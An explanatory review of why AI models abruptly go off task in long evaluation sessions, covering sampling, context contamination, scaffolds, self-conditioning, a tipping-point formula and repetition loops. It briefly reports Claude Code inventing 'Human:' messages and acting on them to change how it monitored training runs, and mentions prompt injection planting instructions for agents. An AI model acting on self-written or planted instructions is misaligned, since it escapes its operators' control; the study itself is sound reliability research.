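# Abrupt off-task outputs in long AI evaluation sessions: causes, detection and effect on results

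## What is an abrupt off-task output, and what could cause one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and testers evaluate them in sessions that can run to hundreds of messages. Occasionally, a model drops its task partway through and produces something unrelated. A widely reported early example dates from October 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by receiving screenshots and responding with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that while staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and began to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

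Anthropic listed the episode among some "amusing errors" and gave no cause. Landymore's *Claude AI Gets Bored During Coding Demonstration* warned against anthropomorphising such systems, then half-jokingly attributed the episode to boredom. Neither the video nor the launch post contains any evidence of boredom. Windows Central wrote of a change in Claude's "train of thought".

That episode involved an older model, which scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally score 70–75%. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes its later models as a significant step forward, but in 2026 users of much newer versions of Claude were still reporting sudden departures from the task.

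### How a model works through a long session

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. To write, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in line with them. The drawn token joins the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next one. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

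p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A lower temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 1, a token whose score is 5 points below the top token's is chosen about once for every 150 times the top token is. At temperature 0.5, it is chosen about once for every 22,000 times. At temperature 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs.

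A long output can therefore contain an odd token by chance alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each token had an independent one-in-a-million risk of starting a digression. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens in a session would then have a 39% chance of at least one digression. Once written, the digression would also influence later output, because each new token depends on the text before it.

That text is the context, which is everything the model receives when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the instructions, all earlier messages, tool results, the model's own past outputs and the output in progress. The maximum size of the context is called the context window. For current Claude models it is up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Accuracy and recall decline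 as the window fills, an effect that developers call context rot.

A model only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that passes it messages, manages its context and runs its tool calls, which are requests to run a command or a program. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes a common design in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study published in October 2025. The scaffold first gives the model a message describing its role and another containing the task. The model replies with an output that may include hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and asks for the next output, repeating this loop until the model submits a correct answer or reaches a limit. In the case study, nine models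 attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, or records of runs. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long.

Sometimes the model replies without calling a tool, which leaves the loop with nothing to run. The scaffold then automatically inserts a message where a user's message would go. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* documents the default message in Inspect, the Institute's testing software. It begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and goes on to remind the model to submit its answer if it has finished. If the model has just written a farewell, the farewell stays in the context and the run continues after the automatic message.

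Long runs can also outgrow the context window. By default, Inspect's standard agent stops at that point, but evaluators can switch on compaction, which shortens the context so that the run can continue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes several methods: replacing older messages with a model-written summary, deleting old tool results, or discarding the oldest part of the conversation. By default, compaction starts when the context reaches 90% of the window. The log still keeps the full history, so someone reading it may see a warning or test result that the model no longer had when it left the task.

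Evaluators use these runs to measure capabilities or dispositions. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, such as whether it can solve a hacking puzzle. A disposition evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and calls these tendencies "propensities". A sudden departure from the task can spoil either measurement, because once a model stops working on a puzzle, evaluators can't tell whether it could have solved it or what it would have done along the way.

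### Definition and neighbouring behaviour

An abrupt off-task output departs, within one or a few messages, from the task the model was working on, when nothing in the instructions called for the change. This definition depends on what an observer can find in a transcript, not on the cause, so it covers outputs caused by a server fault as well as those caused by a habit learned in training.

Gradual drift is a slow departure from the task or the instructed behaviour over many messages, with no single point of change. In the cybersecurity case study, two models that the UK AI Security Institute anonymised as B2 and B3 seemed to become wordier and less coherent as their transcripts grew. The boundary between gradual drift and an abrupt off-task output is not perfectly sharp, since a run can drift for a hundred messages and then suddenly go off task.

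Ordinary wrong answers fall outside the definition too. A model that submits the wrong password for a puzzle is still working on the puzzle.

Refusals are harder to classify as off-task because they respond to the task by declining it, but they ruin a capability measurement as thoroughly as any digression. In about 30% of its transcripts, a model labelled B4 wrote almost nothing except variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* attributes such refusals to safety training and lists them separately from resignation, where an agent concludes that the task is unsolvable or starts asking the user for help.

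Some detours serve the task. An agent may stop writing code to install a missing program or look up an error message, and Anthropic reported that the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet would correct itself and retry when it met obstacles. A single message is often not enough to distinguish a useful detour from a digression. An agent that opens photographs of Yellowstone while building a website about national parks is working on its task, and later messages can provide evidence of this by showing whether it used what it found.

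### The forms these outputs take

The clearest form is a change of subject, as in the Yellowstone episode. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported a milder case in which hundreds of users had seen Claude tell them to go to sleep during ordinary conversations, often more than once and often with the time of day wrong.

In a repetition loop, the model repeatedly produces the same text, reasoning step or tool call. Model B1 in the cybersecurity study fell into such loops. It made 80% of its tool calls to the tool for submitting answers, which could only check whether a proposed answer was right.

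Text in the wrong language or with broken characters is the easiest form to spot. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server misconfiguration in August 2025, after which a few people who asked questions in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the reply.

Resignation means that the model declares the task finished or hopeless and stops working on it. Model B2 ended one attempt with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!", although the session had no other participant. A resignation is off-task when the model stops looking for files that are there, but not when it correctly reports that the files it needs are missing.

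In the last form, the model writes another speaker's turn. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking, usually a system, a user or an assistant. The model normally writes only the assistant's part, but it can produce the others. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a model generates text under the user's marker, to see whether it can write a plausible reply to the assistant's last message. This is a problem when the model does it without being asked. In April 2026 Young reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written itself messages beginning "Human:" while monitoring training runs on its own. It acted on these invented messages, including instructions to change how it monitored the runs.

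The forms can overlap. B4 submitted its refusals with the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, so those transcripts contain both a refusal and a repetition loop. An agent whose whole run breaks down may show several forms one after another.

### Four candidate sources

For each output in a long session, the scaffold assembles the context, the model computes scores from that context, other software picks the tokens, and the scaffold acts on the result. An off-task output can start at any of these steps.

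One possible cause is a fault in the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and choose its output tokens. Anthropic traced the Thai greeting to an optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fitted the context. The same model with the same context would have answered normally on a server without this fault.

The cause may instead be the scaffold or the environment. A scaffold can lose part of the context or label a message with the wrong speaker. The environment, which includes the files, programs and web pages the agent works with, can break or contain text that diverts the agent. When Anthropic launched computer use, it warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will process. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with environment problems first in capability evaluations, because these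 problems confound the measurement.

Material in the context, such as past errors, false beliefs or irrelevant text, can also make later outputs worse, even when everything around the model works correctly. Such material is called context contamination. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that a single early mistake can affect the rest of a long run because most current agents have limited ability to notice and undo it.

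Finally, the model may have a learned disposition, which is a tendency that training has left in its weights and that appears across different tasks, scaffolds and servers. The cybersecurity study offers some support for this, because its nine models failed in distinct ways on the same puzzles in the same scaffold. A4 switched back and forth between approaches, A1 wrote that it had exhausted them all, and B1 repeated itself. The shared scaffold cannot by itself explain these differences. But the models came from two developers and did not all have the same context limit, so differences in context or serving could account for part of the pattern.

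What an off-task output looks like is a poor guide to what caused it. For example, Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, at first blamed the scaffold for the invented user messages, because he thought it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. He later added that people had met similar problems in other interfaces and with other companies' models, often as a conversation neared its context limit. That would fit a problem with the context better than a bug in one program. One commenter replying to Young suspected that the markers separating the speakers had failed, and another blamed the training data. Nobody in either discussion ran a controlled comparison, and the screenshots fit all of these explanations.

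Repetition is just as ambiguous, since it can come from the model or from its scaffold. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic traced this partly to a bug that deleted the model's older reasoning at every turn, which made the model seem "forgetful and repetitive". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, stressed that the models themselves were not to blame. To a user, an agent that repeats a step because its scaffold has erased the record of the first attempt looks much like one with a built-in tendency to loop.

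Causes can also act in sequence. A serving fault might insert one stray sentence into the context. The model continues from it, the scaffold's automatic message prompts the model to proceed, and the run is still off task fifty messages later, long after the server has recovered. The cause that started the off-task output is then different from the one that sustains it, and fixing one may not fix the other.

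The Yellowstone episode fits several of these explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved the cursor by counting pixels on screenshots, and in another of the launch recordings it accidentally stopped the recording with a click and lost the footage. A similar stray click, or an unlucky draw of tokens, could have taken it away from the code. Each new screenshot would then have added more photographs to its context. A habit learned in training could also have led it to the same page. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because Anthropic's launch post includes neither a transcript nor the sampling settings.

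## Is it the length of the context that does the damage, or what is in it?

Both length and content can do damage, but content usually does more in the experiments that separate them. In an ordinary run, a longer context also contains more of the agent's own mistakes, abandoned plans and irrelevant tool output, so researchers have to hold either length or content fixed while they change the other.

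### Length alone

The simplest test is to keep the task the same and pad the input, as Du and colleagues did in 2025. According to Serval's summary of their result in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models did worse even when the padding was only whitespace, and even when they could retrieve everything they needed. Whitespace contains nothing false or distracting, so length alone seems to harm performance.

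In practice, performance can fall much more steeply. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate dropped from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The relevant information was still in the context window, but the agents mostly failed by losing track of their objective and getting stuck in loops. A longer history also contains more material that could mislead an agent, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

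### A model's own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the context's length from the effect of its content with a very simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words integers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the right answers are 12 and then −18. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure on turn 50 can't mean that turn 50 was too hard.

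The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Some decline is what anyone should expect from small errors adding up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the task length at which success falls to s:

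H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so a small gain on single questions can mean a large gain on long tasks.

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the run, that each step is independent of the others and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopted these assumptions for illustration, but their own experiment broke the first two, because accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on and depended on what had happened earlier. The third is doubtful for real agents, which can sometimes notice and undo a mistake. Even a slow decline in accuracy shortens the horizon substantially. If the error rate started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point with each step, the horizon would be 29 steps instead of 69.

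To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, with a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so that part of the fall comes from length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to the history. Length cannot explain this additional fall, because the histories were about equally long. The additional fall is called self-conditioning, which means that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

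Length reduced accuracy much less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. A hundred turns of this task is a short context by current standards, since each turn adds only a word and a number, so these results don't show that length is harmless in a window of a million tokens.

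Self-conditioning also can't explain a model's first mistake, because until then the history contains no mistakes. The horizon H ends at the first mistake, so self-conditioning has no effect on it in this task. Self-conditioning does affect the rest of the run, including whether the model returns to working normally after its first mistake.

### Why do thinking models escape?

Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, which makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Developers also train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results.

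Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer, not just a likely continuation of the text. Or the model may work out each turn afresh because its reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

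Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop them from getting worse as the history filled with errors. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better, but this both shortens the context and removes old errors, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The method also suits a running total far better than a task whose early instructions still matter.

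The evidence for immunity comes from one family of models. The same researchers also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models without written reasoning reached six at most. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. However, a single long calculation doesn't test how a model reacts to a history of its own mistakes.

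The cause of self-conditioning is still unconfirmed, but it may come from pretraining, in which language models learn to predict the next token of existing text. Text with many errors tends to continue with more errors, so a model that has learned this pattern might add more errors to a history that already contains many. Sinha and colleagues point out that models learn from correct examples in a prompt in much the same way, so this useful ability may also make bad examples harmful.

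The researchers also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. Using existing annotations of failed agent runs, they estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are weak evidence because the researchers searched for annotations that described an agent repeating its mistakes, and an agent that lacks a skill will fail the same way each time whether or not it can see its earlier attempts.

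### Irrelevant text and corrupted values

A context can be harmful without containing any mistakes. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a 400-step bookkeeping task. Each message contained a record with a short code, two integers and a random token. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored these parts separately because a single pass-or-fail score would not show which part failed first.

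Without added text, the counter never went wrong in 8,000 steps on either of the two machines Serval used. Errors in processing the current record stayed fairly steady, at about 0.4% per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. On one machine, its error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

That rise may come from the length of the context or from the number of items in it, and the experiment cannot separate the two. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it did not get worse at these. The late errors came from duplicates that lay 150 or 300 steps back and from false alarms on new codes, which rose from 1 to 39. By then the model had hundreds of codes to confuse with one another.

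Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and fake codes before each record. The counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one machine 63% of all lines had a wrong count. The block was in the current message but not kept in the history, so at step 100 it made the context only 14% longer. Runs without the block reached step 400, with about four times as much history, and their counters never failed, so the added length can hardly explain the errors.

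A list of the codes seen so far roughly halved the rate of duplicate errors, but it too made the counter fail in every run. It was shorter than the irrelevant block but did more damage to the counter. Repeating the full rules before every record led to a duplicate-recognition error within 25 steps in all eight runs that Serval tried. Designers of scaffolds often add reminders to keep an agent on task, but on this model some reminders disrupted work that had been going well.

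In a follow-up, Serval made the model's own last count 10 too high at some point after step 100 and left the rest of the history unchanged. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. It kept adding one, so each later step was locally correct. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

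This clearly shows that one false value can persist, but the result comes from a small model without thinking. Serval also cautions against inferring a mechanism from it, because several could produce the same behaviour. A model that could recount the records would have had everything it needed to find the error.

### False beliefs in notes, and errors that return

Many agents keep notes or receive summaries of their earlier work. A false statement in either could do as much harm as Serval's false count, and perhaps more. When compaction replaces old messages with a summary, the agent can no longer check the summary against the originals. If the summary wrongly lists a file as missing, the agent may have no reason to look for it again.

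There is less controlled evidence for this than for the effect of wrong answers in the history. In one ALFWorld failure that Sinha and colleagues examined, an agent's early memory note left out which objects it had visited and what it had found. According to the annotator, this "set a precedent" for all its later notes, which left out the same details. The case fits self-conditioning, but the agent might have written poor notes throughout regardless of the first one. Replacing the first note with a good one and continuing the run would distinguish the two explanations.

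Corrections may not last either. Serval cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes coding agents that repeated failed tool calls more often as their conversations grew. One plausible reason is that a correction leaves the error in the context, where it can keep influencing the model. Serval's reminders worked, but the model received one before every message, so it is unclear whether a single reminder would have been enough. The continued influence of the error is therefore a hypothesis. A direct test would compare runs in which a later message corrects the error with runs in which the researcher deletes it.

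### What longer runs can and cannot show

Researchers often have only finished runs to study, and these are harder to interpret. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs in which agents working on bugs in real Python projects edited the right part of the code but still submitted a faulty fix. In 39.7% of these runs, the agent had reached the correct code and then abandoned or spoiled its progress, a pattern the researchers call coherence collapse. The rate was 21.7% in the shortest quarter of the runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter.

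The increase in collapse with length came almost entirely from thrashing, in which the agent edits the relevant file at least three times and none of those edits survives. Thrashing rose from 10.5% of the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% of the longest. Repeatedly rewriting a file makes a run longer, so thrashing may cause the length rather than the reverse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which causes the other. The definition also makes very short runs less likely to count as thrashing, because they have little room for three edits. Difficult bugs could also lead to both longer runs and more failed attempts.

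The other pattern was unrelated to length. In about 10–11% of failures in every quarter, the agent wrote something close to the correct fix and then damaged it with a later edit. In five runs the agent at one point wrote exactly the official fix, and all five intermediate versions passed the full set of tests. One of the agents, Qwen3-32B, fixed a bug in the web framework Django at turn 34. Fourteen steps later it tried the same fix again, accidentally deleted a neighbouring line and broke the program.

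These agents were still working on their bugs, so most of the cases are not off-task outputs. In one case that comes closer, GPT-5 was repairing how Django reads dates and had found the right file. Two of its edits then failed because they tried to replace text that its own earlier edits had changed. It gave up on that file, and its final submission changed an unrelated part of Django. The abrupt switch followed a history of failed attempts, but we can't tell from a single run whether that history caused it.

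Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable strongly predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The odds ratio for conversation length was 1.04, where 1 means no relationship. This supports the view that content matters more than length. However, a user with a persistent delusion could have prompted both the earlier bad replies and the later ones.

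### How a gradual change can have a sudden effect

Contexts mostly change a little at a time, but a gradual change can still produce an off-task output within a message or two. The scores of possible next tokens can shift gradually, but the software has to pick one token. At temperature 0 it picks the token with the highest score, so a tiny shift in scores can be enough to switch the model from continuing the task to doing something else.

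At higher temperatures the switch is more gradual but still steep. If one possible token continues the task and another begins a digression, the software at temperature 1 picks the digression about 5% of the time when it scores 3 points lower, 27% when it scores 1 point lower, and 73% when it scores 1 point higher. Because each token influences the next, a digression that begins with only a narrow margin between the two tokens can become the most likely continuation a few sentences later.

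This reasoning shows that a gradual build-up could cause an abrupt off-task output, but not that real ones arise this way. A rare token drawn by chance, a server fault or a strange tool result could also start one without any build-up. Recorded token probabilities could help separate these cases, because in a gradual build-up the digression should become more probable before it appears.

### Is there a formula for the tipping point?

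Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported that Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, had found a formula that predicts when a chatbot will switch from acceptable answers to dangerous ones. They also analysed the harmful conversations. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* reports that the work was published in *Patterns* on 8 October 2026. The derivation appears in their February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), which also focuses on chatbots that run offline on phones.

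The formula describes attention, which is how a model draws on earlier text. Models represent pieces of text as vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, measures how much they overlap. Attention takes a weighted average of the earlier pieces, giving more weight to those that overlap more with the current one.

Let B stand for a typical good output, D for a typical bad one, and P_1, P_2 and so on for the pieces of the conversation so far. In the simplified model, the next output is whichever of B and D overlaps more with the weighted average. Suppose the model has already produced n good outputs. The last of them, B, sets the weights, so an earlier piece P_i has a weight proportional to exp(P_i·B / T), where T is a scaling constant. The bad output wins once

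Σ_i (P_i·D − P_i·B) exp(P_i·B / T) + n (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T) > 0

Solving for n gives the tipping point, rounded up to a whole number:

n* = Σ_i (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B / T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours good outputs. The denominator measures how far each new good output pushes the model towards the bad one. Good outputs push the model this way whenever B overlaps more with D than with itself.

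The February preprint includes a two-dimensional example with B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation consists of a neutral piece, A = (0.4, −0.3), and some other content, C, each appearing twice. With T = 1 and C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula gives 0.14, so the output flips after one good answer. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.3, so the output flips after four. This modest change in the context delays the flip by three answers.

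The derivation is sound for this simplified model, but it depends on the lengths of the vectors. B can overlap more with D than with itself only if D is longer, so a delayed switch would be impossible if both had the same length. Real models rescale their vectors repeatedly and have many attention units, layers and other components. The first formula, which Johnson and Huo (2025) called "exact" in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, applies to a single basic attention unit. The February version for full models is explicitly approximate. In July, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) found that adding layers delays the switch even in an attention-only model.

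The tests are less impressive than the headline result. Europa Press reported that the formula succeeded in 18 of 19 cases across seven models, the same figures as in Johnson and Huo's May preprint. The formula had to predict whether a switch would come immediately or later. Johnson and Huo gave each model three loaded prompts, such as "Is the Earth flat?", for a total of 21 cases. The formula was right in 19, and leaving out two borderline cases produced the 18 of 19. The largest model had 12 billion parameters and the others had 410 million or fewer.

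In the February tests on the six smaller models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13, because most of the switches were immediate. A guesser with that 72% success rate would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time. The reported significance tests instead compare the formula with a guesser that is right 50% of the time. The 18 cases also reuse the same three prompts, so they provide less evidence than 18 cases with different prompts would.

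Johnson and Huo's way of measuring success has a more basic problem. They let the model generate one token and predicted an immediate switch if the text then already favoured D. They used the same kind of dot product to record the observed switch, which they defined as the first step at which the text overlapped at least as much with D as with B. For immediate switches, the prediction and the observation are therefore nearly the same calculation.

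A separate check avoided this problem by having Claude and human readers classify 704 generated sentences by meaning. In 16 of 18 cases, they agreed with the vector method on whether a bad output had appeared. In the other two, the vector method treated negated sentences such as "The Earth is not flat" as bad. The check supports the method for recognising bad outputs more than it supports the formula for timing them. It also counted off-topic and degenerate sentences as bad, so it would have recorded a switch if a small model had merely started rambling.

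Nobody outside the companies can compute the formula for commercial chatbots, because the internal vectors are not public. Europa Press reported that independent tests of leading chatbots showed exactly the patterns the formula suggests, but the comparison in the February preprint is looser. Johnson and Huo matched general features of the formula to a study in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content. Differences between topics and between repeated attempts fit the formula, but they would also fit many other explanations.

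The physicists also asked the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. Only the order of the questions changed, so this is a small demonstration that the arrangement of a context can matter as well as its length and content. The published example comes from GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in current systems.

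The formula would also be difficult to apply to off-task outputs, because someone has to supply sample phrases for both the good and the bad outcome before the run begins. That is feasible for a known danger such as medical misinformation, and perhaps for a familiar failure such as declaring a task hopeless. It is much harder for an agent that might leave its code to look at photographs of Yellowstone, because nobody would have anticipated that behavior.

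## Why do models fall into repetition loops, and what happens when a loop breaks?

Repetition loops are easier to study than most off-task outputs, because researchers can recognise a loop without knowing in advance what the model will write. They can also provoke loops reliably, for example by giving a small model hard mathematics at temperature 0. Experiments explain fairly well how loops start and why they last, but there is much less evidence on what happens when they end.

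### Which models loop, and on what?

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each model tried each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures. A response counted as looping only if a long phrase recurred many times. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less often as the temperature rose.

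Smaller models looped more. In a family of three models that DeepSeek built from Qwen, the looping rate at temperature 0 was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found that larger models looped less in failed attempts at the same competition.

Developers often train a small "student" model on reasoning written by a larger "teacher", a method known as distillation. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained this way on reasoning from QwQ-32B. At temperature 0, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so copying alone can't explain the difference. Pipis and colleagues infer that errors in what the student learned are a key cause. The student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of attempts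 at the 20 hardest and 13% at the 20 easiest, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Hard steps can lose out to easy ones

One of the AIME problems involves sorting twelve letters into pairs. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order and never reached the next useful step. Pipis and colleagues show mathematically how training can make a model favour restating a known fact over finding the next step of a proof, which is harder.

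Suppose that the training data contain n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the data show the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, the same one everywhere, with probability p. Now suppose that the model can't tell the situations apart. It has to use a single set of probabilities for all of them: q_0 for the easy step and q_1 to q_n for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

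L = −p ln(q_0) − [(1 − p) / n] Σ_i ln(q_i)

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, each probability equals its weight in this formula:

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step keeps its probability of 0.30, and the five hard steps split the remaining 0.70, so each gets 0.14. The correct step was more than twice as likely as the easy one in the training data, but it is less than half as likely in the model. At temperature 0 the software always takes the easy step, and if that step leads back to the same situation, the model loops. With p = 0.3, three indistinguishable hard steps are enough to make the easy step the most likely, because 0.70 / 3 is less than 0.30.

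The proposition describes an extreme case, since real models can tell some situations apart. To test whether the effect still occurs in a real network, the researchers trained a small one of about 85 million parameters on walks through a graph. Each walk began at a start node next to a junction with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At every node, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The choice of branch is very hard to learn for networks trained to predict the next node, although every later step is easy.

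At temperature 0, the trained network often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the branches were shorter, the network learned to choose the right one and the loops disappeared. This supports the explanation well, because the researchers changed the difficulty of the choice but left the easy alternative in place.

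### Small errors can persist

Loops also appeared when no step was hard. In another version of the task, the training walks picked a branch at random and returned to the start after each dead end, so an ideal network would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.20. The trained network's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, and they tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0 the network always takes the most probable branch, so these small errors sent it down the same dead ends repeatedly. It visited its most-visited branch 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases.

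Some of this persistence must come from what the network has learned, and not only from self-conditioning on the earlier choices in its text. Its second choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though at temperature 0 the second choice never enters the text.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake several more times. Unlike the model stuck on alphabetical order, it made progress through its reasoning on each attempt, but the reasoning was wrong in the same way each time.

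Better training data removed this kind of loop in the graph task. The researchers trained a network on walks that slightly favoured untried branches, and at temperature 0 it reached the goal every time without revisiting a branch.

### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

Many developers recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. In the worked example, at temperature 0.2, the software still picks the easy step about 90% of the time and the correct step 2% of the time. At temperature 1, it picks the correct step 14% of the time, so the model will eventually get past the hard point. But the correct step is still only a fifth as likely as in the training data. A model that kept returning to this point until it got the step right would need about seven tries on average, compared with 1.4 if it had learned the correct probabilities.

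The graph experiments show the same drawback of randomness when a network's errors are large. Pipis and colleagues trained one network on walks that sometimes explored a wrong branch. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit in 72% of cases, while the perfect learner almost always did. Randomness worked much better when small, persistent errors were the only problem. A positive temperature then raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than they should have been.

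In an evaluation, a model can stop visibly looping and still waste much of its token budget. In the AIME tests, the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's at temperatures where looping had nearly disappeared.

### LoopBench and two kinds of loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test of 700 items divided equally among seven tasks that tend to provoke loops. Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds a solution by repeated approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, puzzles about who is telling the truth, path planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions tell the model to write out every step.

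The researchers distinguish number loops, in which digits repeat in a cycle, from statement loops, in which the model repeats sentences or steps of reasoning. The table gives the share of LoopBench items on which some of the models looped.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
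| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
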